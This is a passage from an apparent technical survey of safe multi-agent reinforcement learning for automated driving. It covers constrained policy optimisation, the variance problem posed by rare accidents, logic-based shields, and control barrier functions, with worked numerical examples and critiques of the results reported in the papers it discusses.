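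The program replaces reward and cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. It averages the divergence over states instead of taking the largest value, so a policy may change a lot in a rare state, such as a cyclist appearing from behind a van, without using up much of the allowance. It estimates $c$ from a finite batch. The designer chooses $\delta$ independently of $\nu$.

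Within the trust region, the linear approximation of the cost can fall by at most $\sqrt{2\delta\, b^\top H^{-1}b}$. If the policy exceeds its budget by more than that, no permitted step meets the budget, and MACPO takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing cost. If the theorem's conditions held, the policy would never exceed the budget and would never need a recovery step. *SafeDiSTL* lists sampling error, local approximations and finite line searches (tests of a limited number of step lengths) as reasons why practical updates do not guarantee that every trajectory satisfies the constraint.

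Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots in two benchmark suites of their own, Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite. They report that both consistently satisfied the constraints with rewards comparable to those of unconstrained methods. This is good evidence that the approximations can work on robot-control tasks, but little evidence that they would work for separate vehicles that have to agree on who goes first.

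### Neighbourhoods and leaders

The error term sums over all agents, so each extra car leaves less room for the others to change their policies. One remedy is to let each car's estimates depend only on nearby cars. *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restricts each agent's advantage function to its neighbourhood and bounds the resulting error. SS-MARL (Scalable Safe MARL, 2025) passes messages between nearby agents so one policy can handle a varying number of neighbours. Both ideas suit traffic in which distant cars hardly affect one another, but are less suited to a dense queue, where one driver's braking can spread back through dozens of cars.

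Zheng and Gu instead have the agents decide in turn. In their model, a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action and a follower responds. The leader chooses its policy by anticipating the follower's best response, and each agent has its own cost budget. This removes the symmetry at the crossing because the leader can go and the follower waits in response.

The first of the two algorithms, for a short list of possible actions, enumerates every joint action and discards those whose predicted future cost exceeds the limit. It applies this check at every state, so it is stricter than a limit on the average cost per episode, but the neural network that predicts the cost may be wrong. The second algorithm, for continuous steering and throttle, gives the leader's action to the follower's policy as an input: $a_1=\mu_1(o_1)$ and $a_2=\mu_2(o_2,a_1)$. The two cars act at the same moment, so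 the leader's choice has to reach the follower before either moves. On a road, this would require a radio link with negligible delay or a very accurate prediction of the leader's action.

The experiments used highway-env, a simulator of simplified road traffic, with two learning cars in each task. In the merging task, the method for discrete actions had no collisions after training converged, while Bi-AC, a leader-follower method without a limit on expected harm, still collided about 10% of the time. Zheng and Gu write that their method "guarantees 100% safety" in this task, but that figure is the rate observed in a single simulated scenario. Their convergence analysis concerns learning and does not show that cars controlled by the trained networks will never crash.

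Their intersection task closely resembles the crossing, with a leader driving north, a follower driving east and no traffic lights. The continuous method earned almost the same reward as MACPO and was slightly safer than the baselines, which also included MAPPO-Lagrangian and Bi-AC. On a racetrack it earned several times as much reward as the baselines. Zheng and Gu attribute this partly to the follower's knowledge of the leader's action, so the comparison tests communication as well as the learning rule. They tested only pairs of vehicles, but describe extensions to many, with either several leaders and followers or a chain in which each car needs the decisions of all earlier cars before it can act.

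### Turning a limit at every moment into a smooth target

*Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the budget with a stricter requirement. A function $c(x)$ is at most zero in safe states, and the agents must keep $c(x)\le0$ at every future moment while minimising a running cost, such as distance from a target.

The difficulty is that the best achievable cost jumps where the condition becomes impossible to meet, and neural networks approximate jumps badly. Wang and colleagues therefore add a number $z$, a trial limit on the running cost, and learn

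$$V(x,z)=\min_{u}\ \max\Big\{\max_{\tau\ge t} c(x(\tau)),\ \text{total running cost}-z\Big\},$$

where $u$ stands for the agents' controls. The best safe cost is the smallest $z$ for which $V(x,z)\le0$.

For example, suppose a robot has a fast route with cost 3 that passes too close to a wall, giving it a worst $c$ of 0.5, and a slow route with cost 5 and a worst $c$ of −0.2. With $z=4$, the fast route scores 0.5 because it is unsafe and the slow route scores 1 because it is over the limit, so $V=0.5$ and the trial fails. With $z=5$, the slow route scores 0 and the trial succeeds. The fast route's low cost can't offset its safety violation, as it could with a penalty that was too small.

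Earlier methods of this kind sampled $z$ at random during training and searched for the right value at every step of deployment. Wang and colleagues compute the best $z$ during training, so the policy needs no search when it runs. They prove that the exact $V$ is the unique solution, in a suitable sense, of the equation that their networks approximate, but the proof doesn't cover the learned estimate of $V$. If the learned estimate of the worst future $c$ is positive, no value of $z$ passes the test, and the algorithm limits $z$ to a preset range and continues training.

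Wang and colleagues tested the method with two to eight agents. In some tasks, small groups of discs moved on a plane among obstacles. In others, each agent controlled some joints of a simulated running robot near walls. None of the tasks involved driving. Baselines included MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and an earlier epigraph method. An episode counted as a violation if it broke the safety condition even once, a stricter measure than average cost. In their plots, the new method has nearly the lowest cost and violation rate in every task, and MACPO tends to be overly conservative. The violation rates show that training aimed to meet the safety condition but did not guarantee it. When they set $z$ below its computed value, violations rose sharply while cost fell only slightly.

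### Correcting the car that could have avoided the risk

A training method must also determine which car should change. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) assigns the correction according to avoidable risk. It addresses merging from a slip road in mixed traffic, where only some of the vehicles are learning agents.

For each action a car could take, a generative model predicts eight possible futures for each learning car, and the algorithm estimates risk as the average harm in the two worst. It then compares the risk of the action taken with the expected risk under a safer reference policy, which favours low-risk actions by weighting each action's probability by $e^{-\text{risk}}$. Suppose a car is equally likely to choose an action with risk 2 and one with risk 0. The reference policy takes the risky action about 12% of the time and has an expected risk of about 0.24, so a car that takes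 the risky action is responsible for an excess risk of about 1.76.

This does not fully remove the bias towards whichever car was aggressive first. In the earlier crossing example, where the northbound car goes 90% of the time and the eastbound car 10%, ordinary gradients pushed the eastbound car to hold back nine times as strongly as the northbound car. If a crash has a cost of 1 and each car's risk is the average of the worst quarter of outcomes, the share that Teng and colleagues use, the responsibility rule still assigns the eastbound car nearly twice as much responsibility, because a crash is almost certain on the rare occasions when it goes.

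The update starts with a trust-region step to increase reward. If the estimated cost of the new policy leaves enough room under the limit, the algorithm accepts it. Otherwise it looks for a nearby policy that meets the cost limits and reduces risk most for the cars with the most responsibility. If it cannot find one, it gradually weakens the responsibility requirements and then drops them. If that also fails, it keeps the old policy. The cost limit in the experiments was 75, with 5 set aside for estimation error and 5 as a safety margin, so an accepted policy needed an estimated cost of at most 65. The cost combines collisions with a measure of how soon two vehicles would collide at their current speeds, so the limit does not correspond to any particular crash rate.

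Teng and colleagues used a modified highway-env with a 520-metre main road. Simulated human drivers followed standard car-following and lane-changing models with 5% random disturbances. The seven baselines included plain MAPPO, the merging method Safe-MAA2C and a controller that plans ahead with a model. They tested each method for 300 episodes at each traffic density.

| Traffic | Learning cars / simulated human drivers | Episodes with a crash: CARGO | Best baseline | Successful merges: CARGO | Best baseline |
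|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2–3 / 2–3 | 2.00% | 2.33% | 88.00% | 83.33% |
| Medium | 3–4 / 3–4 | 2.67% | 5.67% | 50.67% | 48.33% |
| High | 4–5 / 4–5 | 4.67% | 10.67% | 31.00% | 18.67% |

The paper's main result for dense traffic is that its method had 56% fewer crashes and 66% more successes than the best baseline on each measure. About one episode in 21 still had a crash, and fewer than a third ended with every car from the slip road safely merged. In the remaining 64%, nobody crashed, but at least one car failed to merge. In light traffic, the method had six crashes in 300 episodes, compared with seven for the best baseline.

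In dense traffic, removing both responsibility and the preventive update from the method raised the crash rate from 4.67% to 14.33%. Keeping the preventive update but spreading responsibility evenly raised it only to 6.67%. However, average speed fell from 22 to 14 metres per second, and the success rate fell to 13%. Assigning responsibility to the right car seems to help traffic flow more than it reduces crashes.

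Teng and colleagues also replaced their safety update with MAPPO-Lagrangian while keeping the rest of the system. The crash rate in light traffic was then 22.67%, compared with 10.67% for plain MAPPO, which has no cost limit. This result comes from one combination in one task, and does not show how a well-tuned MAPPO-Lagrangian would do by itself.

Their theorems show that an accepted policy meets its cost limits, provided that the estimated cost plus the allowance is at least as high as the true cost for every agent and every candidate policy. They chose the allowance of 5 by experiment, and write that such margins do not establish unconditional safety.

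### What a met budget permits

If the limit is one expected collision per 100 episodes and each episode covers half a kilometre, a policy can meet it and still have a collision every 50 km. At that rate, someone who drove 15,000 km in a year would have 300 collisions.

CARGO's result in dense traffic is of the same order. If each crash involves two of about nine vehicles, a given vehicle crashes in roughly 1% of its merges. A commuter who made two such merges every working day would crash about every ten weeks. These merges are harder than most driving, so the rate does not apply to ordinary roads, but it shows that even the best of these simulated results falls far short of what a usable car would need.

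A policy can also meet a limit on average harm while failing every time in one situation. If one episode in 100 contains a stopped lorry, a policy that always hits the lorry but never crashes otherwise meets the same limit. The training objective does not distinguish this policy from one with a 1% crash risk in every episode, although an engineer would regard them very differently.

A tighter limit is the natural response, but the algorithm then has trouble measuring whether the policy meets it. Suppose the limit is one collision per million episodes, each batch has 1,000 episodes, and the policy crashes once in 10,000 episodes, a hundred times too often. About 90% of batches contain no crash, and after each of these the algorithm wrongly lowers the penalty on harm by a small amount. In the others, the measured crash rate is at least a thousand times the limit, and the algorithm raises the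 penalty so much that it increases on average.

### Rare accidents and the learning signal

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, made a general argument out of this difficulty. Let an episode earn −$r$ if it contains an accident, which happens with probability $p$, and between −1 and 1 otherwise. Accidents lower the expected reward by $pr$. If $pr$ is small, the learner may prefer a reckless policy that completes more overtaking manoeuvres. To hold accidents to a probability of $p$, the designer therefore needs a penalty much larger than $1/p$. But their lemma shows that

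$$\mathrm{Var}[R]\ \ge\ pr^2-\big(pr+(1-p)\big)^2\ \approx\ pr^2 .$$

Their example of an acceptable accident probability $p$ is $10^{-9}$. If the accident penalty $r$ is ten times $1/p$, then $r$ is $10^{10}$ and $pr^2$ is $10^{11}$, from which the lemma subtracts only 121. The standard deviation of the reward is then about 316,000, while the rewards of two accident-free episodes differ by at most 2. Estimating the average reward to within about one point would take about 100 billion episodes. An accident would occur, on average, only once in a billion episodes.

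According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, subtracting a baseline from the reward, a common way to reduce variance, doesn't help much because the baseline is just as hard to estimate. A separate cost signal doesn't avoid the problem either, because the multiplier $\lambda$ has to become about as large as $r$ to deter such rare accidents, and $\lambda$ times the cost then varies just as much.

The argument applies to learners that sample accidents at their natural rate and receive no earlier warning. CARGO's cost provides such a warning because it rises as two vehicles approach each other, and near misses are far more common than crashes. The usefulness of this warning depends on how well near misses predict crashes.

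A simulator can also make accidents frequent by starting cars in dangerous situations. Suppose 1% of simulated episodes end in an accident, and the algorithm gives each accident a weight of $10^{-7}$ to restore the true probability of $10^{-9}$. The weighted penalty is then 1,000, and the variance falls from $10^{11}$ to about $10^4$. This is a strong reply to the lemma, because the lemma assumes nothing about where the episodes come from.

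To choose the weights, however, the designer must know how often each dangerous situation occurs on the road, including how often people do unexpected things. The policy also gets no training on situations that nobody put in the simulator. In practice, experimenters often make dangerous situations frequent without using weights. Zheng and Gu, for example, start their cars in positions and at speeds that can lead to a collision unless the cars adjust. This is a sensible way to practise avoidance, but the resulting crash rates are not estimates for ordinary traffic.

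### Learned choices under fixed constraints

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard constraints should be kept outside the learning system, and split the policy into two parts. The learned part chooses "desires", which are a target speed, a position across the lanes and, for each other vehicle, whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep a distance from it. A conventional planner, with no learned components, then looks for the trajectory that best fits these desires. It rejects any trajectory that leaves the road or comes close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at nearly the same time. A reckless desire should therefore lead to an awkward manoeuvre at worst, and training no longer requires an enormous penalty to prevent crashes.

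They also made each learning problem about ten times shorter by separating high-level choices, such as whether to change lanes, from brief low-level ones. This helps because the variance of the learning signal grows with the number of decisions, and a merge takes about 250 decisions at ten per second.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated their method on a double merge, in which cars enter from both sides and many need to cross to the other side. They first trained the policies to imitate human drivers. They then split the cars into two groups and trained one group while keeping the other's policies fixed, swapping the groups' roles over ten rounds. This resembles the turn-taking that Alatur and colleagues later analysed, but it has no comparable proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used proprietary software and data, describe the work as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment,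 and give no crash rate.

Their claim that the planner always ensures safety is too strong. The planner checks distances against predicted trajectories, which other drivers may not follow. If two such cars both plan to go first and predict that the other will yield, both planners can approve trajectories that collide. The plans in their experiments also cover only one second. At 16 metres per second, the speed in their example, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs two seconds to stop. It can therefore follow a plan that satisfies every constraint and still reach a point where braking can't prevent a crash.

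## Shields that block unsafe actions, and why they stay in grid worlds

A shield checks whether the agents can stay safe indefinitely, unlike a planner that checks only one second of driving. It uses a precomputed list of all the states in a model of the task from which they can do so, and blocks any action that could lead to a state outside the list. This guarantees safety within the model, whatever the policies have learned, but the length of the list limits where shields can be used.

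### Building a shield in four steps

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) brought shields to MARL and explained them with an example, slightly simplified here, of two robots in a corridor of six squares. The blue robot starts to the left of the orange one. At each step, each robot moves one square left or right, or stays where it is. Each robot earns a reward for reaching either end of the corridor, but they have no room to pass each other.

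**Write the rule.** The designer states the safety rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Let $g$ be the number of orange's square minus the number of blue's. The rule is

$$\Box\,(g\ge 1),$$

where $\Box$ means "always". This forbids the robots to share a square ($g=0$) or swap squares ($g=-1$). Software then turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads events one by one and enters a bad state when something breaks the rule. The automaton's states act as a memory, which matters for rules such as "once a car has entered the crossing, no other car enters until it has left". A shield of this kind can enforce only rules whose violation shows up after finitely many steps. "Both robots eventually arrive" is not such a rule, and two robots that wait forever satisfy the shield perfectly.

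The designer builds a **finite abstraction**, a simplified model of the corridor. With blue on the left, the robots can stand in the corridor in 15 ways, but the rule depends only on the gap, which has five safe values, so the model can use five safe states. It needs no probabilities, but it must include every possible outcome, which is easy to get wrong. For example, if the robots are on squares 5 and 6 and both try to move right, orange is against the wall and stays where it is, so blue hits it. A model that assumes every move succeeds would miss this crash. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that they wrote several versions of their abstractions, each with subtle but serious bugs, before they had accurate ones.

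The algorithm solves the **safety game** by treating the robots as one player and everything they don't control as the opponent. It starts with all the states in which the rule holds and deletes any state where no joint action is certain to lead to a state still on the list. Each deletion can leave other states without a safe joint action, so the algorithm repeats this step until no more states can be deleted. The remaining states are the winning region. In the corridor, all five gaps remain because both robots can always stay put.

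Now suppose the robots have momentum. In a longer corridor, each can change its speed by at most one square per step before it moves, and both are approaching at three squares per step. If both brake, the gap shrinks by four squares in the next step, then by two, and then not at all. The first pass deletes gaps of up to four at this speed, since a crash follows at once. The second deletes gaps of five and six, because even braking leads to states that the first pass deleted, so no joint action can prevent a crash two steps later. The robots therefore need a gap of at least seven.

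The shield permits only actions that stay in the winning region. In the original corridor, without momentum, the robots have nine joint actions. At a gap of three or more, the shield permits all nine. At a gap of two, it blocks the one in which both robots move into the square between them. At a gap of one, it blocks five, including the two in which both robots move the same way. Moving together would be safe in the middle of the corridor, but the model records only the gap, not where the wall is. Restoring the robots' positions to the model would allow the shield to permit those moves, but would require 15 states instead of five.

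*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways to connect a shield to a learner. In pre-shielding, the agent chooses only from the safe actions. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces any unsafe choice. ElSayed-Aly's shield uses post-shielding and changes as few agents' actions as possible. If the blue agent stays and the orange agent tries to move onto blue's square, the shield makes orange stay too, and orange receives a small penalty so that it learns not to try.

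### One shield for every agent

The shield in the corridor is centralised: a single component sees the joint state and every proposed action. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested such shields with two agents on four grid maps. Without a shield, agents trained with CQ-learning, a method in which agents consider each other only when they may conflict, averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in evaluation. With the shield they had none, and on three of the four maps they also earned more reward. Raising the collision penalty instead of adding a shield did not reliably eliminate collisions for agents that learned independently, and on two maps those agents stopped pursuing their targets.

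The same team could not build a centralised shield for more than two agents on these maps. Some counting shows why. Four agents on a 10 by 10 grid have at most $100^4=10^8$ joint positions. A simple description of a car needs about five variables, say two coordinates, a heading, a speed and a steering angle. With only 20 levels per variable, four cars have

$$20^{4\times5}=20^{20}\approx10^{26}$$

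joint states. A computer that checked a billion states per second would get through the grid in a tenth of a second and the cars in about three billion years. It would also have to check several joint actions in each state and go over the list repeatedly. Solvers can handle large groups of similar states at once, and measuring positions relative to one car removes two of the 20 variables, so the real work may be smaller than the count suggests. But 20 levels is very coarse. On a 200-metre stretch of road each level covers ten metres, about two car lengths.

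Even much smaller problems are difficult. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to compute a centralised shield for three cars in a single lane, a system described by just three speeds and two gaps. They stopped the computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete.

### What continuous motion adds

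A grid robot moves directly from one square to another, so its square fully describes its position. A car can be anywhere in a ten-metre cell, and the abstraction has to allow for every position in it.

Suppose a car is between 0 and 10 metres along the road, travelling at 14 to 16 metres per second. Half a second later it has moved 7 to 8 metres and is between 7 and 18 metres along, in either the same cell or the next one. The finite model records only the cell, so it allows both outcomes at every step. In the model, a car doing 15 metres per second can therefore stay in one cell indefinitely or advance a full cell every half-second, which amounts to 20 metres per second. A shield for the car behind must be safe in both cases, so it will require a much larger gap than the physics does, or there may be no winning region at all.

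Smaller cells reduce these phantom movements, but halving the cell size in all 20 variables multiplies the number of states by $2^{20}$, or about a million. The designer also has to check what happens between decisions, since two cars can touch in the middle of a step even if they are apart at its start and end. On a grid, the designer only has to ban cars from swapping squares.

### Smaller shields and the joint actions they lose

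ElSayed-Aly and colleagues reduced the computation by dividing the map among several shields, an approach they call factored shielding. Each shield covers a block of squares and checks only the agents inside it. In their grid tests, each block was three squares by three, so two agents in a block had at most 81 joint positions, however large the map was. An agent can cross from one block to another only if both shields allow it. Otherwise, it stays where it is.

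This rule slows agents at the borders. Suppose the corridor is divided between squares 3 and 4, blue is on square 2, orange is on square 3, and both try to move right. Blue has to wait because the other shield might block orange's move, leaving orange on square 3. Moving together would be safe, but neither shield has enough information to approve it. In a queue of cars, gaps would form in the same way at every border. With four agents in an open space, the factored shields prevented every collision over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, there were 14,419 collisions in the harder of two tasks, but the agents earned more reward in that task.

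Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the delays by letting the borders move. Agents that are far apart have separate shields. When they come close, their shields merge into one that uses all their states and actions, and it splits again when they separate. On grid maps with four agents, this took fewer steps than factored shielding and was also free of collisions. But if all the agents gather in one place, as cars do at a busy junction, the shields merge into a centralised shield with all its drawbacks.

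Xiao and colleagues look only $k$ steps ahead so that they can compute shields quickly enough while the agents move. Brorholt and colleagues object to dynamic shields because safety for $k$ steps doesn't imply safety afterwards. A short lookahead can fail for the robots with momentum. A shield that looked one step ahead would accept a gap of six at full speed, because the robots are still two squares apart after one step of braking. A lookahead longer than the time needed to stop would solve the problem in that corridor. Xiao and colleagues prove safety at every step, but their proof relies on a safe action still being available each time the program recomputes a shield.

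All these shields need some exchange of information while the agents act. Melcer and colleagues removed this need by splitting a centralised shield into one list of permitted actions per agent. The safe joint actions often do not form a product set, so the split has to exclude some of them. The algorithm starts with one safe joint action and tries to add individual actions one at a time, keeping each only if every combination it creates is safe.

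When the gap in the corridor is two, the algorithm might begin by allowing both robots only to stay. It can add "right" for blue, since orange stays, and then "left". It can add "right" for orange but not "left", because blue might move right into the same square. The result permits six of the eight safe joint actions, and only blue may enter the middle square. If the algorithm had considered orange first, only orange could enter it.

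If a shield's rule involves memory, each agent must also be able to update its own copy of the shield from what it observes. The copies can stop matching if the next state depends on an action that one agent took and the other could not see. The algorithm rejects additions that would cause this.

On the four grid maps, the centralised shield permitted an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions and the decentralised one 22.07. These averages include states in which the robots are too far apart to collide, so they understate how much the shields restrict robots that are close together, where coordination matters. Returns were still similar on most maps, and neither kind of shield was consistently better. The largest drop in average return, from 88.4 to 80.3, was on the Pentagon map with random starting positions.

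The robots did not need to exchange messages, but both had to observe the same relative positions. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, describe this as a strong assumption that most real tasks do not satisfy. At the crossing with the hedge, the two cars may not agree on whether a cyclist is there. The method also starts from a centralised shield, so the problem of computing one remains. Before duplicate and unreachable states were removed, the shield for two robots on a grid had 71,130 states, and one for two particles with momentum had 170,348.

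### Obligations that other agents can rely on

A shield can be small from the start if it is built on assumptions about the other agents. Brorholt and colleagues show this with a platoon of ten cars. The environment controls the front car, and each of the nine followers observes only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

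No shield can enforce this alone for a follower in the middle, because the car behind might hit that follower. In the model, a collision brings both cars to a standstill, and the follower can then no longer control its distance from the car in front. The designer therefore builds the follower's shield on the assumption that the car behind will not hit it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no such assumption, and the designer can prove the guarantees one after another from the back of the platoon to the front.

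Local shields take far less computation than a centralised one. The whole platoon has ten speeds and nine gaps, which would give about $5\times10^{24}$ states at 20 levels each, while one follower's three variables give 8,000. In the three-car problem with gaps limited to 50 metres, the centralised shield took 78 minutes to compute and the local ones took three seconds. For the full range of gaps, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine followers could use copies of it.

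Proving the guarantees in order avoids circular reasoning. Suppose each car is only required to avoid a crash at the crossing, and a separate proof for each car's shield may assume that the other car does so. Both proofs would then succeed even if both cars always went, because each assumes that there is no crash, which is what it is supposed to prove. In a platoon the dependence runs in one direction, but at a junction two cars may each need to rely on the other.

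In June 2026, Adalat and colleagues offered a way to allow such mutual reliance. Their contracts assign each agent an obligation written in temporal logic. The algorithm combines the environment model with an automaton for each obligation and solves one game for all the obligations together. It keeps a state only if it can give each agent a nonempty list of allowed actions such that every combination of them satisfies all the obligations and leads to another state it keeps. It certifies the contract if it keeps the starting state and the obligations together imply the overall safety rule. At the crossing, the eastbound car's own shield would enforce its commitment to wait, which lets the northbound car go. The circular argument about avoiding a crash fails the test because "both go" breaks both obligations.

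In Pressure Plate, one of their test tasks, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through the doors to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until somebody reaches the goal. Separate shields have to keep the runner out of the doorways, because a holder might step off its plate. If a contract obliges the holders to stay on their plates until the goal is reached, the runner can go through.

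Brorholt and colleagues leave the designer to find suitable guarantees, which they call an art. Adalat and colleagues search for contracts automatically, among formulas of limited depth. For the platoon, the program examined 12,001 candidates and certified 22. During training it tries the certified contracts and increasingly favours those with a high recent team reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, so the proof covers all of training. The agents must agree on the current contract during training but exchange no messages when they act. A team can reach the best safe behaviour only if one of the certified contracts permits it, and even then the program is not guaranteed to settle on that contract.

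In three of the six tasks, no set of ordinary local shields could enforce the chosen rule. Where such shields existed, agents using the contracts earned more reward than agents using those shields, and nearly as much as a shielded team under central control. The tasks were small, with two or three controlled agents. On a road, an obligation would bind only the cars that carry the matching shield.

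### Which results go beyond grids

| Shield | Tested on | Agents | Collisions or other violations | Effect on reward | Information shared while acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues) | Four grid maps | 2 | None | Higher than without a shield on three maps, slightly lower on one | All positions and proposed actions |
| Factored (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues) | The same maps; open space divided into fine steps | 2; 4 | None | 0.1 to 36 points below the centralised shield on the maps | Positions and actions within a block, requests at borders |
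| Decentralised (Melcer and colleagues) | Four grid maps; a grid with momentum | 2 | None | From 8 points below the centralised shield to 12 above | No messages, but both agents need the same view |
| Dynamic (Xiao and colleagues) | Grid maps; a continuous plane | 4; 4 to 12 | None with known dynamics | On the plane, no lower than with collision penalties alone | States and actions within each merged group |
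| Ordered guarantees (Brorholt and colleagues) | Single-lane platoon | 9, plus a front car | None observed | Much better than random shielded driving | No messages |
| Contracts (Adalat and colleagues) | Five grid tasks; a three-car platoon | 2 or 3 | Excluded by proof within the model | Close to central control where ordinary local shields exist | No messages |

Some shields have therefore been tested outside grid worlds. The ten-car platoon is the closest to real driving, since its cars have speeds in metres per second and need time to slow down. Within the limits set by the shields, the learned policies also kept the cars closer together. The penalty, the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds, fell to 26,435 (an average gap of about 29 metres), compared with 71,871 (about 80 metres) for cars that chose randomly among safe actions.

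But the cars have no steering, and the model rounds their motion to discrete states. Once per second, each car chooses to accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared, or to coast. Braking at that rate from 20 metres per second, a car needs 100 metres to stop. If a car ahead braked at 8 metres per second squared, as a real car can, it would stop in 25 metres. A follower limited to the model's braking would need a gap of at least 75 metres to avoid it. The follower would need stronger braking too, and the designer would have to recompute the shield for the new range of behaviour. The platoon used by Adalat and colleagues is simpler still, with speeds between 0 and 2 and gaps of up to 20.

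The particle tests by Xiao and colleagues use an unbounded plane, where agents have momentum and shields for the whole space cannot be computed in advance. With known dynamics and an added action for hard braking, 12 agents had no collisions in testing, while agents trained only with collision penalties averaged between 27 and 44. When Xiao and colleagues removed the braking action and had the program learn the dynamics from 300,000 practice runs, the shields no longer guaranteed safety. With up to eight agents, the safety rate, apparently the share of steps without a collision, stayed above 90%, though even 95% would mean a collision in one step out of 20. They acknowledge that errors in the learned model could undermine the guarantee and leave that problem open.

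In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis go further and learn the shield itself when the designer has neither a model nor a safety rule, though still only for cooperative agents that observe the full state. This avoids much of the work of building an abstraction, but it leaves no independent description of the world against which to prove the shield correct.

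Xiao and colleagues included one baseline that doesn't need a table of discrete states. It used control barrier functions, which limit each agent's controls based on a continuous measure of the current state's safety. When the dynamics were known, this baseline also had no collisions. It earned slightly more reward than dynamic shielding with four agents but less with 12.

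## Barrier functions and braking plans for continuous vehicles

A control barrier function (CBF) replaces the shield's table of states with a function $h$ of the state that is nonnegative where the system is safe and negative where it is not. For example, $h$ could be the gap to the car ahead minus the smallest gap allowed. A computer can evaluate $h$ for any position and speed, so the designer does not have to divide the road into cells. But even if $h$ is nonnegative now, a car with limited brakes may be unable to keep it nonnegative.

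### A limit on how fast the margin shrinks

When a car decides at regular intervals, the barrier condition is

$$h(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,h(x_k),\qquad 0<\lambda\le 1,$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$ and $\lambda$ is the largest fraction of the margin that may disappear in one step. With $\lambda=0.2$, a margin of 10 m may shrink to 8 m, then to 6.4 m, and so on. If the margin starts at zero or above and the condition holds at every step, the margin never becomes negative.

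A safety filter applies this condition to whatever the learned policy proposes. If the policy proposes the control $u_{\text{nom}}$, the filter solves

$$\min_{u\in\mathcal U}\ \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\lambda)\,h(x_k),$$

where $\mathcal U$ contains the controls that the engine, brakes and steering can deliver, and $x_{k+1}$ depends on $u$. A proposal that meets the condition passes unchanged. Otherwise the car uses the closest control that does meet it. If the condition is linear in the control, this is a quadratic program (QP), a type of problem that computers solve quickly. In traffic there is a margin for each pair of cars and for each car and lane edge, and the control has to satisfy all the conditions at once.

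The filter can run on each vehicle separately. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gives each learning agent barrier functions based on local information, because a centralised shield can be infeasible when some agents don't cooperate or communication is delayed.

### How a one-step condition brakes too late

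Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h approaches a stationary lorry. It makes ten decisions per second, covers 1.39 m per step and can brake at 6 m/s². With $\lambda=0.2$, the gap may shrink by up to a fifth in each step, so the filter lets the car keep its speed until the gap is about 7 m. But the car needs about 16 m to stop, so even if it then brakes fully, it hits the lorry at about 38 km/h.

To keep satisfying the condition from that point, the car would have to lose a fifth of its speed each step, a deceleration of 28 m/s². No control in $\mathcal U$ achieves that, so the minimisation has no solution.

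A smaller $\lambda$ would prevent this crash. With $\lambda=0.043$, the car has to lose only 4.3% of its speed per step, which is just within its braking limit. However, the filter then starts to slow the car at a gap of 32 m, twice the stopping distance. The right $\lambda$ also depends on the car's speed, and at 100 km/h it would have to be half as large.

The filter in this example lacks recursive feasibility, the property that a safe control exists now and at every later step. A CBF is called valid if some available control satisfies its condition at every state it classes as safe. Otherwise, it is called a candidate. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, note that no general method produces a valid CBF when controls are limited, and that people often use candidates without guaranteeing that they are valid.

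### Barriers learned from data

One response is to train a neural network to find $h$. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a barrier and a control policy together, in a method called MDBC. Each agent's barrier depends on its own state and what it observes of its neighbours. Training penalises the networks when they violate any of three conditions: the barrier must be clearly positive at starting states, be clearly negative in dangerous states, and not fall too fast along a trajectory. If these conditions held everywhere for every agent, no agent would ever enter a dangerous state. Qin and colleagues compare the conditions to a contract, since each agent can keep its own part using local information but is safe only if the others keep theirs.

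The networks accept any number of neighbours, so a policy trained with eight agents can run on many more. Qin and colleagues copied it to as many as 1,024 simulated agents and found low collision rates. They state that the method cannot guarantee 100% safety, because the conditions may fail in situations that the training samples did not include. They also give a statistical bound on such failures, but it applies to data drawn in the same way as the training data. When the finished controller runs, its own actions affect which situations it meets, and these may differ from those in the training data.

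*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) addresses a flaw in how such methods label their training data. A fast robot one metre from a wall hasn't crashed, but it may be unable to stop in time. If training treats that state as safe, it imposes conditions that no barrier function can satisfy. GCBF+ therefore runs the latest policy forward, for 32 steps in most tasks, and labels a state safe only if no collision occurs during those steps. In a test with agents that control their acceleration, cutting this lookahead to four steps lowered the safety rate.

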